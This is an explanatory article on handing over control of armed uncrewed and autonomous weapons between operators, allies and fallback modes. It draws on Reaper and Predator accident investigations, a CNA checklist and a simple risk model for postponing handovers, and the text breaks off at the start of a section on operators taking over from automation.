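# Transferring command and control of autonomous weapons between operators, allies and fallback modes

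## What is transferred: command, control and the authority to fire

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. During a mission, one operator may pass the system to the next at the end of a shift, one country's forces may pass it to another's, and software may take over a task from a person or give it back. A failed radio link may leave the system with no operator. A handover is the transfer of control from one controller to another, which may or may not include permission to attack.

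Handovers happen in the air, at sea and on land. Most of the public record concerns uncrewed aircraft, mainly remotely piloted ones whose crews still pick the targets. These are not autonomous weapons in the strict sense, but they pose the same problem of transferring control of an armed machine, and the problem is easier to see when there are people on both sides of the handover.

### A nineteen-hour flight

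On 31 August 2025, an MQ-9A Reaper, an armed aircraft that the US Air Force flies by satellite, was returning to base somewhere in US Central Command's area, which covers the Middle East. Its pilot and sensor operator were in a control station in South Dakota.

Flights of this kind normally involve one handover between crews after launch and another before landing. Creech Air Force Base's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities* describes how a launch and recovery crew within line-of-sight radio range gets the aircraft into the air, powers up its satellite terminal and hands it to the mission crew. The UK Government's *Armed Forces Minister visits Reaper operators* describes the same pattern for British Reapers over Afghanistan, with a crew at Kandahar launching the aircraft, a crew in Nevada flying the mission, and the Kandahar crew taking it back for the landing.

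The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, dated August 2026, describes an August flight in which the engine failed while a relief pilot was in control. The original pilot had asked for a restroom break. The relief pilot was serving as operations supervisor and was due to brief the incoming day supervisor, so the day supervisor covered the supervisor's desk. After the engine failed, the original pilot returned, left the relief pilot in control and acted as safety observer. A liaison officer told the crew to attempt a soft forced landing to limit the damage. The crew chose the spot and flew the approach but lost the link below 2,000 feet. The aircraft came down near the chosen spot with its weapons still aboard.

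The investigators blamed this crash on a chafed wire in the fuel control unit, not on the handover. But they listed inadequate planning or briefing among three relevant human factors, and their report is inconsistent about the briefing. They wrote in one passage that the relief pilot received a changeover brief, and in another that it was unclear whether there was one. Even a board of officers investigating a crash may find little record of a routine handover.

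Several things were transferred during that flight, including control, which is the practical ability to direct the system during the mission. When a launch crew hands over to a mission crew, control moves to new people, a new control station (the equipment from which an operator directs the system) and a new control link (the channel between station and aircraft). When one pilot relieved the other in South Dakota, only the person changed. The pilot who leaves is the outgoing operator, and the one who takes over is the receiving operator.

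Command is the authority to set a system's mission and limits and to decide who controls it. One supervisor took over from another without anyone touching the aircraft's controls. The liaison officer never touched the controls either, but influenced how the flight ended. It is hard to tell how much authority the officer was exercising, because the investigators wrote "advised" in one place and "directed" and "instructed" in others. The wording matters because the decision stayed with the pilot only if the officer was advising rather than commanding.

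When the link failed, the aircraft could no longer exchange commands and status with any authorised control station, a state called link loss. This ended positive control, the condition in which one identified operator can command the system and see that it obeys. Whoever had command of the aircraft still had that authority but could not exercise it.

Handovers are also far more frequent than accident reports suggest. AIN's *Remote Control* (2014), an aviation journalist's account of British Reaper crews, put a typical flight at 16 hours and a spell at the controls at two. If every spell ended in a change of crew, a flight would have seven changes, not counting those at take-off and landing.

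### Separating command from control

The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) distinguishes command from control, although military usage treats "command and control" as one thing. The guide, which updates one from 2007, gives programme managers, designers, testers and operational commanders 36 general safety precepts for uncrewed systems of every type. The precepts are recommendations, but a programme that departs from one should record why. The guide does not change the Department's separate directive on autonomy in weapons.

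In the guide, a "command entity" is a human with the authority to command and control the system. The command entity can authorise someone or something else to execute commands, and can withdraw or transfer that authorisation. A "control entity" may be a human, called an "operator", or software. The command entity decides which of the two will have control.

As worded, these definitions also let a control entity authorise another control entity and later transfer that authorisation elsewhere, so one piece of software could pass an armed system to another. As a safeguard, a human commands at every level above the software, and a human operator can always revoke its authorisation. The Department adds that commanders need enough awareness of the situation, and enough time, to use their authority. A commander who learns of a bad handover after the missile has left learns of it too late to do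 so.

### One flies, another may fire

Control consists of several functions that a person or a machine may perform: steering the vehicle, pointing the sensors and operating the weapon. Another is engagement authority, the permission to decide that a particular target may be attacked. Even a two-person Reaper crew divides the work. According to Forces News, the pilot controls the aircraft and runs the mission, while the second crew member operates the sensors and guides the weapons.

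A test in Australia in December 2025 divided the functions among three aircraft. The MQ-28 Ghost Bat is an uncrewed jet built to fly alongside crewed ones. According to its maker, Boeing (2025), an operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, an airborne command aircraft, took "custodianship" of the MQ-28 once it was in the air. An F/A-18F fighter flew in formation with the MQ-28, found and tracked a target drone, and shared the data with the other two aircraft. The MQ-28 adjusted its own position, received authorisation from the E-7A and shot the drone down with an air-to-air missile. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) confirmed the live shot and the E-7A's role as lead aircraft. Australia's air force chief, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test*, said that the custodian in the E-7A gave the authority to engage and fire.

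So the fighter supplied the sensor picture and the E-7A the authority to engage, while the MQ-28 did at least some of its own flying. Neither Boeing nor the Australian military disclosed whether the MQ-28 could have identified and tracked the target alone. Because it waited for a person's permission before it fired, this was not an "autonomous weapon engagement" on the definition used here, although Boeing calls it one.

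The same split can occur between two people. Suppose a pilot on the ground flies an armed aircraft while a controller elsewhere, with a better view of the battle, holds engagement authority. The pilot can point the aircraft and might even have the release switch within reach, but must not use it until the controller consents. If that pilot hands over to a relief, the relief takes over the aircraft and the switch, but the controller keeps engagement authority. A relief who believes that authority came with the aircraft could fire without the controller's consent.

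Designers can build in this kind of division. The Department of Defense calls this flexible autonomy, which means people can switch autonomous behaviours on or off after deployment without reprogramming. People can safely switch some functions one at a time but others only as a group, and designers may restrict the switching of a function whose only purpose is to reduce risk. A description of someone "taking control" of such a system is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which functions they control.

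### In, on and out of the loop

Three common phrases describe how much control a person keeps over a function. With a human in the loop, the operator approves the machine's important decisions before it acts on them. With a human on the loop, the machine acts without waiting for approval, but the operator can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine carries out the task without human intervention. Different functions of one aircraft can fall into all three categories at once. For instance, it may navigate without human intervention but need an operator's approval to fire.

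The US Department of Defense counts a human as "in the loop" whether they approve a set of targets in advance or approve the shot at the moment of firing. Its precept on weapons release similarly allows either a human to consent to the shot or the control entity to consent under criteria that the operator set or verified beforehand. Under that precept, the launch itself can count as authorisation to fire.

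If an operator approves a list of targets at noon and hands over at one o'clock, the receiving operator takes on a weapon that is already authorized to attack. This handover does not transfer engagement authority, because the first operator has already exercised it. The receiving operator needs to know which permissions are still in force, as well as the aircraft's location and fuel level.

### The kinds of transfer

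Transfers between operators are the most common kind, such as the handover for the restroom break over Central Command's area. The mission stays the same, and the Department requires one operator to have positive control at every point in the transfer.

A commander who delegates to a subordinate transfers command, engagement authority or both, and the machine may show no outward sign of the change. Armies have long-established ways to check that such a transfer has worked. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, describe two that rely on the receiver to show that they understood the message. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they plan to carry out the mission.

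Control can also pass between nations. The US Air Force and Royal Air Force's *Memorandum of Understanding* on the Reaper covers mission control and combined launch and recovery by personnel of the two services in Central Command's area. The receiving operator may then answer to a different government and follow different rules on when to fire.

In a transfer from person to machine, software takes over a function. According to the Royal Air Force, Reaper crews had to fly each take-off and landing by hand from a deployed station, whereas Protector, a newer British aircraft, takes off and lands automatically. Such a transfer can cover one function for a few minutes or nearly the whole mission.

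In a takeover, a person resumes functions that the machine was performing. The US Department of Defense gives the example of a convoy of robotic ground vehicles that civilians have strayed into. The operator needs enough time to regain control before the vehicles do harm.

In the last kind of transfer, control passes from a controller to a fallback, and nobody takes over the system. It follows instructions set earlier, which should bring it to a minimal-risk condition, one chosen to keep the remaining danger as low as possible. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* describes a case from September 2023, when an MQ-9 that had been launched by a crew in Africa developed an electrical fault while a crew in Ohio was flying it. The Ohio crew decided to ditch the aircraft and set it circling over the sea near a US vessel. Shortly afterward, the battery died and the link was lost. The aircraft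 circled for more than two hours until it ran out of fuel. The crew had not set an emergency mission to send it home, and investigators concluded that doing so would have saved it.

Whether a fallback mode is suitable depends on the circumstances. The US Department of Defense defines a safe state as one whose risk is acceptable for the system's current mode and surroundings. By that definition, "weapons armed" is unsafe while troops are moving the system to the front, but safe for everyone except the enemy during an attack.

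### A checklist of 565 questions

For people who must decide whether a transfer is acceptable, the most detailed public list of things to ask comes from the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), the US Navy's federally funded research centre. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, built it from the bottom up. They and their fellow analysts read almost 200 documents, including targeting doctrine, national AI strategies, papers by groups that want autonomous weapons banned, and work on self-driving cars, face recognition and parole decisions. From these they extracted 4,641 separate concerns. They then removed duplicates, largely by hand, along with anything that autonomy did not introduce, anything neither legal nor ethical, and anything nobody could measure, test or act on. That left 565 concerns, each phrased as a question, in 13 categories. (An abstract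 elsewhere in the same document still gives 559.)

They declined to rank the questions, arguing that importance depends on the mission and that counting how often a concern appears in the literature would mislead. The ability to recognise an act of surrender, for example, plainly matters, but it came up in only two documents. Defence specialists reviewed the result. If a specialist objected to a question because it conflicted with their own organisation's position, the question stayed in.

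Under "Transferring command and control" there are eight questions. In shortened form:

- Can the system verify that a request for transfer comes from an authorised human operator?
- Can it determine when the transfer has happened?
- Does it receive notice when a commander delegates control, including engagement authority, to a subordinate?
- Can it pass control back to a commander, or between commanders, without a lapse?
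- Could the transfer cause a loss of command and control, and can it wait until that risk is acceptably low?
- Can the system default to a minimal-risk condition if the transfer fails?
- Can it detect beforehand that no operator is available, and stay in that condition until one is?
- Can a transfer take place between coalition and allied forces?

These questions are useful prompts but work poorly as tests, because none sets a threshold, such as how many seconds make a lapse or how low a risk is acceptable. The question about losing control during a transfer combines two questions, and the reassuring answer is "no" to one and "yes" to the other. Stumborg and colleagues also keep "command and control" as a single term, so a user has to work out each time which of the two is being transferred. A neighbouring list, in the category on continuity of legal accountability (whether an identified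 person answers for the system at every moment), is more precise on one point. It includes a question about whether an operator can take over only the use of force while the machine continues to navigate.

CNA's *Checklist Advances the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* lists considerations rather than requirements, and including an item does not imply endorsement by its compilers or the Defense Department. It involved no tests of aircraft, ships or vehicles, so it is not evidence that any system passes. The answers depend on the mission as much as on the machine, since a link that is dependable over a friendly coast may not be dependable under jamming. When an answer points to more risk, the checklist offers three options: find an alternative, reduce the risk, or decide whether to take responsibility for it. A commander could therefore get bad answers to all eight questions, accept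 the risk, and still have used the checklist as intended.

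## The risk of losing control in a handover, and when to postpone it

### An engine shut off by a camera lever

Early on 25 April 2006, a pilot at an airfield in southern Arizona transferred control of an uncrewed aircraft from one console to the one beside it. The transfer shut off the engine, and the aircraft crashed northwest of Nogales, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was injured. The aircraft was a Predator B, which the US Air Force flies as the MQ-9 Reaper, and US Customs and Border Protection was using it to watch the border.

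The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, traced the shutdown to one lever. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) describes a control station with two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for a Border Patrol agent who ran the camera. On the pilot's console, pushing the lever forward opened the fuel valve, and moving it to the middle closed the valve. On the camera console, the same lever adjusted the camera's iris, and the middle position locked the iris. Camera operators usually left the lever there. If a pilot then moved control of the aircraft to the camera console, that lever now controlled the fuel valve, and its middle position cut off the fuel and stopped the engine.

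The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes a pilot who took over from a colleague at 3:00 a.m. after what he called a normal briefing. When his console later froze, a technician told him to switch to the other one. The pilot phoned his former instructor, who was in a hangar across the ramp, and the technician told him again to switch. The checklist required a pilot in each seat and required the new console's levers to match the old one's before the switch. The pilot met neither requirement, and later told investigators that he was in a "hurry". He switched at 3:32:57. Four seconds later the console displayed an engine-out warning, and at 3:35:03 the station lost all data from the aircraft.

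The investigators thought the pilot could have restarted the engine if he had quickly understood what was wrong. But the main display in front of him was set up for a camera operator and did not show engine data, and the station used the same warning tone for every fault. The technician took the tone for the loss of a satellite link, and the pilot concluded that the second console had frozen too. They turned off the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would fly its preset route for link loss. That route called for a climb to 15,000 feet, but with its engine stopped the aircraft could only glide down until it was out of the radio's line of sight. It had already shut down its satellite link to save its battery.

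The NTSB named the skipped checklist and the absence of an instructor as probable causes. The border agency had approved this pilot to fly only with an instructor in the control station. The other findings make his mistake much less surprising. He had 27 hours on this model and 519 on an earlier one, which had no such lever to match. He had never completed two training items on handovers, one on the ground and one in the air. The station's log listed 16 freezes since the previous December. The station froze twice on the day of the flight, before take-off, and the remedy was to swap the main processor cards between the consoles, which may only have moved the fault to the backup. In July 2004 a US Coast Guard crew had accidentally shut down the engine of a very similar aircraft after switching positions, but restarted it.

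The 22 recommendations in the NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) include a redesign to prevent accidental shutdowns, clearer warnings, a backup pilot and recordings of pilots' conversations. None covers when a pilot should postpone switching.

### Losses in handovers between control stations

On 24 November 2015, a Reaper over US Central Command's area lost its generator while a New York Air National Guard crew was flying it by satellite, leaving it on battery power. Its home runway was 80 minutes away, so the crew headed for one 20 minutes away, where a local crew would take over and land it. The operations director who had to connect the two crews was unavailable at first, and the aircraft waited near the runway. The handover took place about 77 minutes after the generator failed.

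The local crew announced that they had control by typing "ours" in a chat window. The outgoing crew immediately saw that the propeller had gone into reverse thrust, a setting for slowing down on the ground. The aircraft stalled. The local crew typed "take it back", but the link had already dropped, and the aircraft fell about 8,000 feet in under a minute while neither crew had control. The outgoing crew regained control by satellite at about 6,000 feet, but the aircraft was too damaged to land, so they steered it into an unpopulated area. The US Air Force board blamed the local crew for failing to calibrate their station for a Reaper. They may have left the throttle set up for the older MQ-1 Predator, but the board could not interview them.

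On 7 June 2016, a crew in Nevada took over a Reaper from its launch crew at 8,500 feet. Someone had preset a minimum altitude of 9,000 feet. About a minute after the handover, while working through the checklist, the new crew unknowingly engaged that preset, and the aircraft began to climb. The pilot took the climb for a malfunction. He switched to a landing mode, which disables stall protection, then reduced power and went back to the checklist with the nose still pointing up. The aircraft stalled, spiralled and hit the ground about two minutes after the handover. US Air Force investigators found that the two crews had discussed the handover by phone, but that no rule required them to mention preset minimum altitudes. The investigators blamed the pilot for putting the checklist ahead of flying the aircraft, whereas the pilot at Nogales had ignored the checklist.

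The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* of a crash on 6 May 2017 describes a slower failure. A distant crew handed a Reaper to a local crew for landing, and nothing seemed wrong for 22 minutes. Each crew is supposed to load its own emergency route, which the aircraft follows if it stops receiving commands. The new pilot tried to send his, but the aircraft did not receive it. His only check was a brief on-screen message that the route was transmitting, which does not confirm receipt. Less than three minutes after the handover, he powered down the aircraft's satellite modem. The checklist did not require this until after landing, but local crews commonly did it early to free the distant crew for other work.

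On the final approach, a second Reaper transmitting at high power on the ground drowned out the signal from the first. The crew followed the emergency procedure and cut their own transmission, expecting the aircraft to fly their emergency route. It flew the previous crew's route instead. The previous crew had not deleted the waypoints the aircraft had already passed, so it turned back toward the mission area. That route kept the aircraft's line-of-sight transmitters off for the first several waypoints, so the local crew could not see what it was doing, and the distant crew could not reach it because the modem was off. The aircraft ran out of fuel two hours and 13 minutes after the signal failed.

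At least one aircraft lost during a handover was armed. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a Predator carrying a Hellfire missile crashed in the Afghan mountains on 3 October 2009, during a handover between a pilot in the theatre and a pilot in the United States. Investigators blamed "channelized attention", meaning that both operators had focused on part of the situation and lost track of the rest.

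### Drone boats in 2025

At sea, two accidents in US Navy tests of autonomous boats raise similar concerns, although neither has a confirmed link to a handover. In one, on 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a drone boat when the drone boat's engine started. The drone boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. The support boat's captain ended up in the water, according to a Reuters account in Dawn. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that, according to preliminary findings, the drone boat had received an "inadvertent command". The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision Off California* attributes the command to a human participant, but the Navy did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it.

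The same account describes a collision off California the following month. One drone boat stalled, and while officials were working on a software fault, a second struck it and vaulted over its deck. Nobody has publicly tied that collision to a mistaken command.

The towing accident is the more relevant of the two because two parties in effect control a boat under tow. The towing crew decides where it goes, and anyone with a working control link can start its engine. If a person did send the command, somebody should have suspended that person's control before the tow began.

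### How often handovers go wrong

These accidents do not show how dangerous a handover is, because that would also require a count of the handovers that go well, and investigators write only about the ones that fail. Handovers are also so common that some accidents will coincide with one by chance. Task & Purpose, a military news site, describes mid-flight crew swaps as common procedure in its account of a Reaper lost in the Mediterranean during such a swap. The pilots in the August 2025 crash had just swapped places, but the US Air Force blamed the crash on a chafed wire.

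The NTSB published enough about the Nogales aircraft for a rough count of its handovers. It had flown 1,217 hours over 118 flights, and its pilots changed over every couple of hours. If they did so throughout its life, they had about 608 spells at the controls. Excluding the first spell of each flight leaves roughly 490 changes of pilot, none of which destroyed the aircraft. Emergency switches between consoles were far rarer. The log of 16 freezes includes at least two on the ground, so pilots probably made no more than about 15 such switches in flight over the months it covers, and one of them ended in the crash.

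One crash is too few to estimate a rate, and this aircraft is in the record only because it crashed. Still, there were no losses in about 490 routine changes and one in 15 or fewer emergency switches. That difference is large enough that it would be a mistake to assume a calm change of shift and a hurried change of equipment carry the same risk.

### Mostly the settings

In all four accidents that were investigated in detail, the aircraft had or received a setting that the person taking over did not know about.

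| Accident | Handover | Unnoticed setting | First sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nogales, 2006 | One console to the next | Fuel lever in the shut-off position | 4 seconds |
| Central Command area, 2015 | Distant crew to local crew | Throttle not calibrated for a Reaper | Immediate |
| Nevada, 2016 | Launch crew to mission crew | Minimum altitude above the aircraft's actual altitude | About 1 minute |
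| Central Command area, 2017 | Distant crew to local crew | Previous crew's emergency route | 22 minutes |

Weak communication links made two of these cases worse. In 2017, interference started the sequence of events that destroyed the aircraft, and at Nogales the aircraft sank out of radio range. But a link failure alone would probably not have destroyed the 2017 aircraft, because with the right emergency route loaded, it should have stayed near the airfield while the crew tried to reconnect.

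Requiring a briefing before a handover is not enough. The Nogales pilot had a normal briefing at 3:00 a.m., but it covered the flight and not the levers on a console he did not expect to use. The Nevada crews talked beforehand but left out the one number that mattered. The briefing has to include the settings that will take effect when control moves, and ideally someone should read them from both stations and compare them.

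The evidence that unclear authority was a cause is weaker. None of the four investigations lists it, but two of the cases show signs of it. At Nogales, a technician was telling the pilot what to do while the pilot was asking someone else by phone, and the NTSB described confusion in the control station. In 2015, the crew that had just claimed the aircraft tried to return it by chat message while it was falling. Such confusion might matter more on an armed system, because two people could each believe that the other was responsible for holding fire.

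The timings in the last column are also relevant to how long the outgoing operator should stay available. In 2015 the outgoing crew could take the aircraft back because their satellite link still worked, but in 2017 the outgoing crew could not. Three of the four problems appeared within about a minute, so a few minutes of overlap would catch many failures, but the 2017 crew needed the backup until the aircraft was on the ground.

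### Designing the handover out

The most reliable way to prevent a failed handover is to avoid the handover. In the Air Force losses of 2009, 2015, 2016 and 2017, control was passing between two stations, not between shifts at the same station. These cases had a known handover problem, so they are not a fair sample. Still, the pattern is notable because, on the earlier estimate for a British Reaper flight, shift changes outnumber the handovers after take-off and before landing by seven to two. A handover between stations changes the equipment and the link as well as the person.

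If the distant crew could take off and land by satellite, the handovers after take-off and before landing would be unnecessary. But a signal takes about a quarter of a second to reach an aircraft through a geostationary satellite, and the picture takes as long to come back, so the pilot sees the result of each control movement at least half a second late. That delay is tolerable at 20,000 feet but dangerous just above a runway. Landing by satellite therefore depends on the aircraft landing itself while the distant crew supervises.

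Automation can bring in a handover of its own. The Torch's *Pilot error leads to MQ-9A crash*, from a US Air Force magazine, concerns a Reaper that crashed in the US Africa Command area after an automatic take-off. The checklist told the pilot to move the throttle to full once the automatic take-off began. The pilot did not, so when the aircraft switched from automatic to manual control, it obeyed the throttle and lost thrust at low altitude. This was the Nogales problem again, with software in place of the first console: a lever that had no effect before the transfer took effect at the moment of transfer. (Experiments on drivers and pilots who must suddenly take over from a machine belong to the next section.)

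Removing the local crew also removes a backup. If the satellite link fails near the airfield, nobody there can fly the aircraft by direct radio unless a crew and station stay on standby, which eliminates much of the saving.

A simpler approach is to keep the handover but remove the mismatch. The NTSB reported a proposal, made after the Nogales crash, that the station should refuse to transfer control while the levers on the two consoles were in different positions. The investigators could not judge whether this worked, because the border agency and the manufacturer had not released the design details. Alternatively, the aircraft could keep its existing settings after a transfer and ignore each lever on the new console until the receiving operator had moved it to the matching position, so that a forgotten lever would have no effect.

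### Who accepts the remaining risk

Some risk remains in any design, and somebody has to accept it. MIL-STD-882E, the US Defense Department's standard practice for system safety, sets out the process for US military systems. In outline, engineers rate each hazard by how severe its result would be and how likely it is, and a more senior official must accept higher risks. The department applies this process to its safety precepts for uncrewed systems, including the one that calls for positive control throughout a transfer. If a programme departs from a precept, the appropriate risk acceptance authority should review and approve any risk this adds to the system.

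This settles what kind of system goes into service, but not whether an operator should hand over at 2:32 on a particular afternoon with a failing battery. An official who accepts a small average chance of loss per handover has not accepted a much larger chance on a day when the receiving station is misconfigured. The acceptance needs conditions that operators can check during a mission.

Some rules for postponing a handover can be tied to the phase of the operation. A transfer should normally wait while a weapon is in flight, because somebody may still have to guide it or steer it away, and a new operator cannot learn in a few seconds why the first one fired. It should also wait during an attack, because the operator who approved the target knows what would make them call it off. And it should wait during landing, when the aircraft is too low to recover from a loss of control. The 2015 Reaper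 fell about 8,000 feet from an altitude of 14,000 before anyone regained control. If the crews had made the same mistake at 8,000 feet, nobody would have had time to take the aircraft back.

Even in these cases, the block on handovers needs an exception. It is meant to prevent unnecessary transfers, but if the operator guiding a missile is about to lose the link, a rushed handover may be better than leaving the missile unguided.

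### When waiting is worth it

The checklist by Stumborg and colleagues includes the question of whether a transfer can wait until the risk of losing control is acceptably low. This leaves out the risk of waiting, since the outgoing operator might lose the link or the battery might run down in the meantime. It is more useful to compare the risks of transferring now with those of transferring later.

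Let p_0 be the chance of losing control in a handover now, and p_t the chance in a handover t minutes from now. Let h be the chance, in each minute of waiting, that the outgoing operator loses control. The outgoing operator gets through one minute with probability 1 − h, and through t minutes with probability (1 − h)^t. The later handover then succeeds with probability 1 − p_t. Multiplying these gives the chance that everything goes well, and subtracting that from one gives the chance that something does not. So waiting is better if:

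1 − (1 − h)^t (1 − p_t) < p_0

Suppose that a handover has a 4% chance of failing now, but will have a 1% chance in ten minutes, once a storm has moved off the receiving station's antenna. These figures are invented, and although they might suit an emergency, they are far too high for routine use. With nine handovers in a flight, a 4% chance of failure each time would mean losing control on almost a third of flights.

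Suppose a handover now carries a 4% risk of losing control, and waiting ten minutes would reduce that to 1%. If the outgoing operator has a 0.2% chance per minute of losing control during the wait, the total risk of waiting is 2.96%, so the crews should wait. At 0.5% per minute, the total is 5.84%, and they should transfer now. The two options are about equal at 0.31% per minute. When the risks are small, a crew can estimate this in their heads by multiplying the risk per minute by the number of minutes, and wait only if the result is smaller than the reduction in handover risk. In this example, ten minutes of waiting must add less than three percentage points of risk.

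The length of the wait matters as much as the risk per minute. At 0.5% per minute, waiting ten minutes for the improvement is too long, but waiting six would still be worthwhile.

The rule is biased toward transferring now because it counts the outgoing operator's risk of losing control during the ten-minute wait, but not the receiving operator's risk over the same ten minutes if the crews transfer now. A fair comparison counts both. Suppose the outgoing operator's risk is 0.5% per minute and the receiving operator's is 0.2%. Transferring now then has a total risk of 5.90%, against 5.84% for waiting, so waiting is slightly safer, contrary to the rule's advice. If the two operators are equally likely to lose control, the risk during the wait cancels out, and they should always wait for the safer handover. It is therefore better to read h as the *extra* risk per minute of leaving control where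 it is, which is close to zero for a routine change of shift unless the outgoing pilot is exhausted, but may be large for a failing console.

### Consequences and deadlines

The rule also treats every loss of control as equally bad, but some are worse than others. In the first example, with a risk of 0.2% per minute, a ten-minute wait carries a 1.98% chance of losing control during the wait and a 0.98% chance of keeping it until the handover and losing it then. Suppose the aircraft would spend the wait circling above a town, where losing it would be three times as bad as losing it in a handover over empty ground. Weighting the first figure by three gives 5.95, and adding 0.98 gives 6.93. The figure for transferring now is 4, so the crews should not wait.

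A safe fallback can reverse this result. In the second example, with a 0.5% risk per minute, the chance of losing control while waiting is 4.89%. If losing the link would only send the aircraft home along a tested route, the crew might count that as a quarter as bad as a failed handover. Waiting is then the better choice, with a score of about 2.2 against 4 for handing over immediately. A bad fallback, like the stale route of 2017, makes waiting more dangerous than it looks.

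A postponed handover also needs a deadline, which depends on what will run out first: fuel, battery, daylight or the outgoing crew's ability to stay awake. The deadline must fall early enough before then for the crews to finish the handover, notice a problem and take the aircraft back. Without a deadline fixed in advance, postponements that each look sensible can add up to an unreasonable risk. If a crew postpones three times by ten minutes, each time expecting conditions to improve, and they never do, then at 0.2% per minute the total risk is 9.6%, more than twice the original 4%. If no operator can take the system once the deadline has passed, it has to fall back on instructions set earlier.

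The rule is only as good as the estimates that go into it. In the 2015 accident, the miscalibrated throttle made the handover almost certain to fail, but nobody knew about it, so anybody estimating p_0 would have chosen a small number. The crew calculated that the battery could cover both the handover and the landing, so they apparently had some minutes to spare. Checking the throttle would have helped, but more waiting alone would not have, since the aircraft had already waited for the operations director without becoming any safer. Crews therefore usually have no reason to postpone a handover if they will do nothing with the extra minutes.

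At Nogales, waiting would probably have done very little harm. The console had frozen, so the pilot could not command the aircraft from it, but the autopilot was holding altitude, speed and heading. A minute spent matching the levers would have left the aircraft a minute further along the same course. The formula would not reflect this if "losing control" included a frozen screen, so a crew has good reason to define the loss they care about before using the formula.

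### Should a machine be able to say "not yet"?

The obvious objection to letting software do this calculation and postpone the transfer on its own is that it gives the software some control over who commands the weapon. If a commander orders control to pass from one operator to another and the software delays the transfer by ten minutes, the software has determined who controls the weapon during that time.

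The objection is most serious when the outgoing operator is the reason for the order. The commander may think the operator is about to attack the wrong people, or the enemy may have captured the control station. Ten minutes is more than enough time to fire a missile. An enemy that had captured the station could also exploit the rule by jamming the receiving station, which could make the transfer look so risky that the software would leave control with the captured one.

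Postponing a handover of control need not delay the transfer of command. The new commander can take command at once and give orders through the outgoing operator until the handover is safe. Engagement authority can also end immediately, even while the outgoing operator is still steering. A sensible design would carry out a "stop firing" order at once, before settling when to transfer control. This limits the harm that a delay can do, provided that the software disables the weapons itself and does not rely on the outgoing operator to comply. It does not prevent an operator who still has control from flying the aircraft into a building.

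The system could instead warn operators but never block a handover. This would leave the decision with people, and it suits uncertain estimates such as the chance that a link will fail in the next ten minutes. But warnings have a poor record. At Nogales the technician heard the alarm and misread it, and in Nevada the pilot missed both the visible and the audible stall warnings. Those warnings came after the handover, when the crews were already in trouble. A warning before the handover that names the mismatched lever should work better, though a pilot in a hurry may still dismiss it.

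Another reply is to let the system block the transfer but allow a person to override the block. The override should take a deliberate step, and the system should record who used it. The effort of overriding compared with fixing the problem also matters. If overriding had been slower than moving one lever, the Nogales pilot would probably have moved the lever. The commander should also have the right to override, not only the outgoing operator. Otherwise, an operator whom the commander wants to remove could decide whether to leave.

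The last reply is to allow only fixed blocking conditions, such as mismatched levers or a weapon in flight. The machine then makes no estimate and has no discretion, because people have decided beforehand, in public or at least on paper, when a transfer may not start. Similarly, an electrical interlock stops a lift from moving with its doors open but does not determine where the passengers go. This only partly answers the objection, because a decision a designer made years ago now overrules a commander who can see the situation. A faulty sensor could also report a false mismatch and keep control at a failing station.

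It seems best for the system to block a handover on a short list of conditions that it can measure directly and that an operator can usually correct in seconds, and to only warn, not block, when the reason is an estimate, including any result of the delay rule. The commander should be able to override every block. The weapons should go safe the moment the order to transfer arrives, except for any weapon already in flight. If the outgoing station may be in enemy hands, the commander should skip the calculation and take control away from it at once, even at a high risk of losing the aircraft.

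## Returning control to a person who has not been in control

A handover can work exactly as designed and still leave nobody effectively in charge. The control link is up, the aircraft obeys the new station, and the log shows who has control, but the receiving operator may have no idea what to command. An operator who was watching another aircraft a moment ago has to notice the request, understand the situation, decide what to do and then do it. The equipment can record when the operator accepted control and when they pressed a button, but not when they understood the situation.

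The problem is worst when an operator takes over from software, because the operator can learn only what the software's designers chose to display. A relief pilot, by contrast, can question the pilot who is leaving.

### Situation awareness

At that moment, the operator lacks situation awareness. The standard definition, by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, applies it to weapons. At the first level, the operator perceives what is there; at the second, they comprehend what it means for the mission; and at the third, they can project what will happen next.

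Suppose an operator takes over an armed drone that is following a truck. They reach the first level when they see a truck heading north, and the second when they realise that it is the approved target and is leaving the open ground where an attack was acceptable. They reach the third when they work out that it will be in a crowded market within a minute. An accurate display can provide the first level almost at once, but the other two depend on knowing the mission's purpose and what has happened so far.

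### The hardest moments and the least practice

The classic account of why takeovers go badly is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants. Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators. Operators therefore get the tasks nobody could work out how to specify, and lose the easy work that would have kept their skills fresh. A takeover usually happens because something has gone wrong, so it demands more skill than normal operation from someone who has had less practice.

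Her second argument is that an operator needs time to build up knowledge of the current situation. An operator who has been running a plant by hand remembers their predictions and decisions about it, rather than a set of raw readings. She noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who has to take over immediately from automatic equipment does not have that time.

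Asking the operator to watch the machine constantly does not solve this. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. Puscas writes that more reliable automation makes its supervisors less likely to be ready when it fails. Human supervision did not prevent US Patriot missile batteries from shooting down friendly aircraft in 2003.

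Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and ran no experiments herself. But her argument implies that people perform worst shortly after taking over, and there is some evidence on that.

### The first minutes after a change of operator

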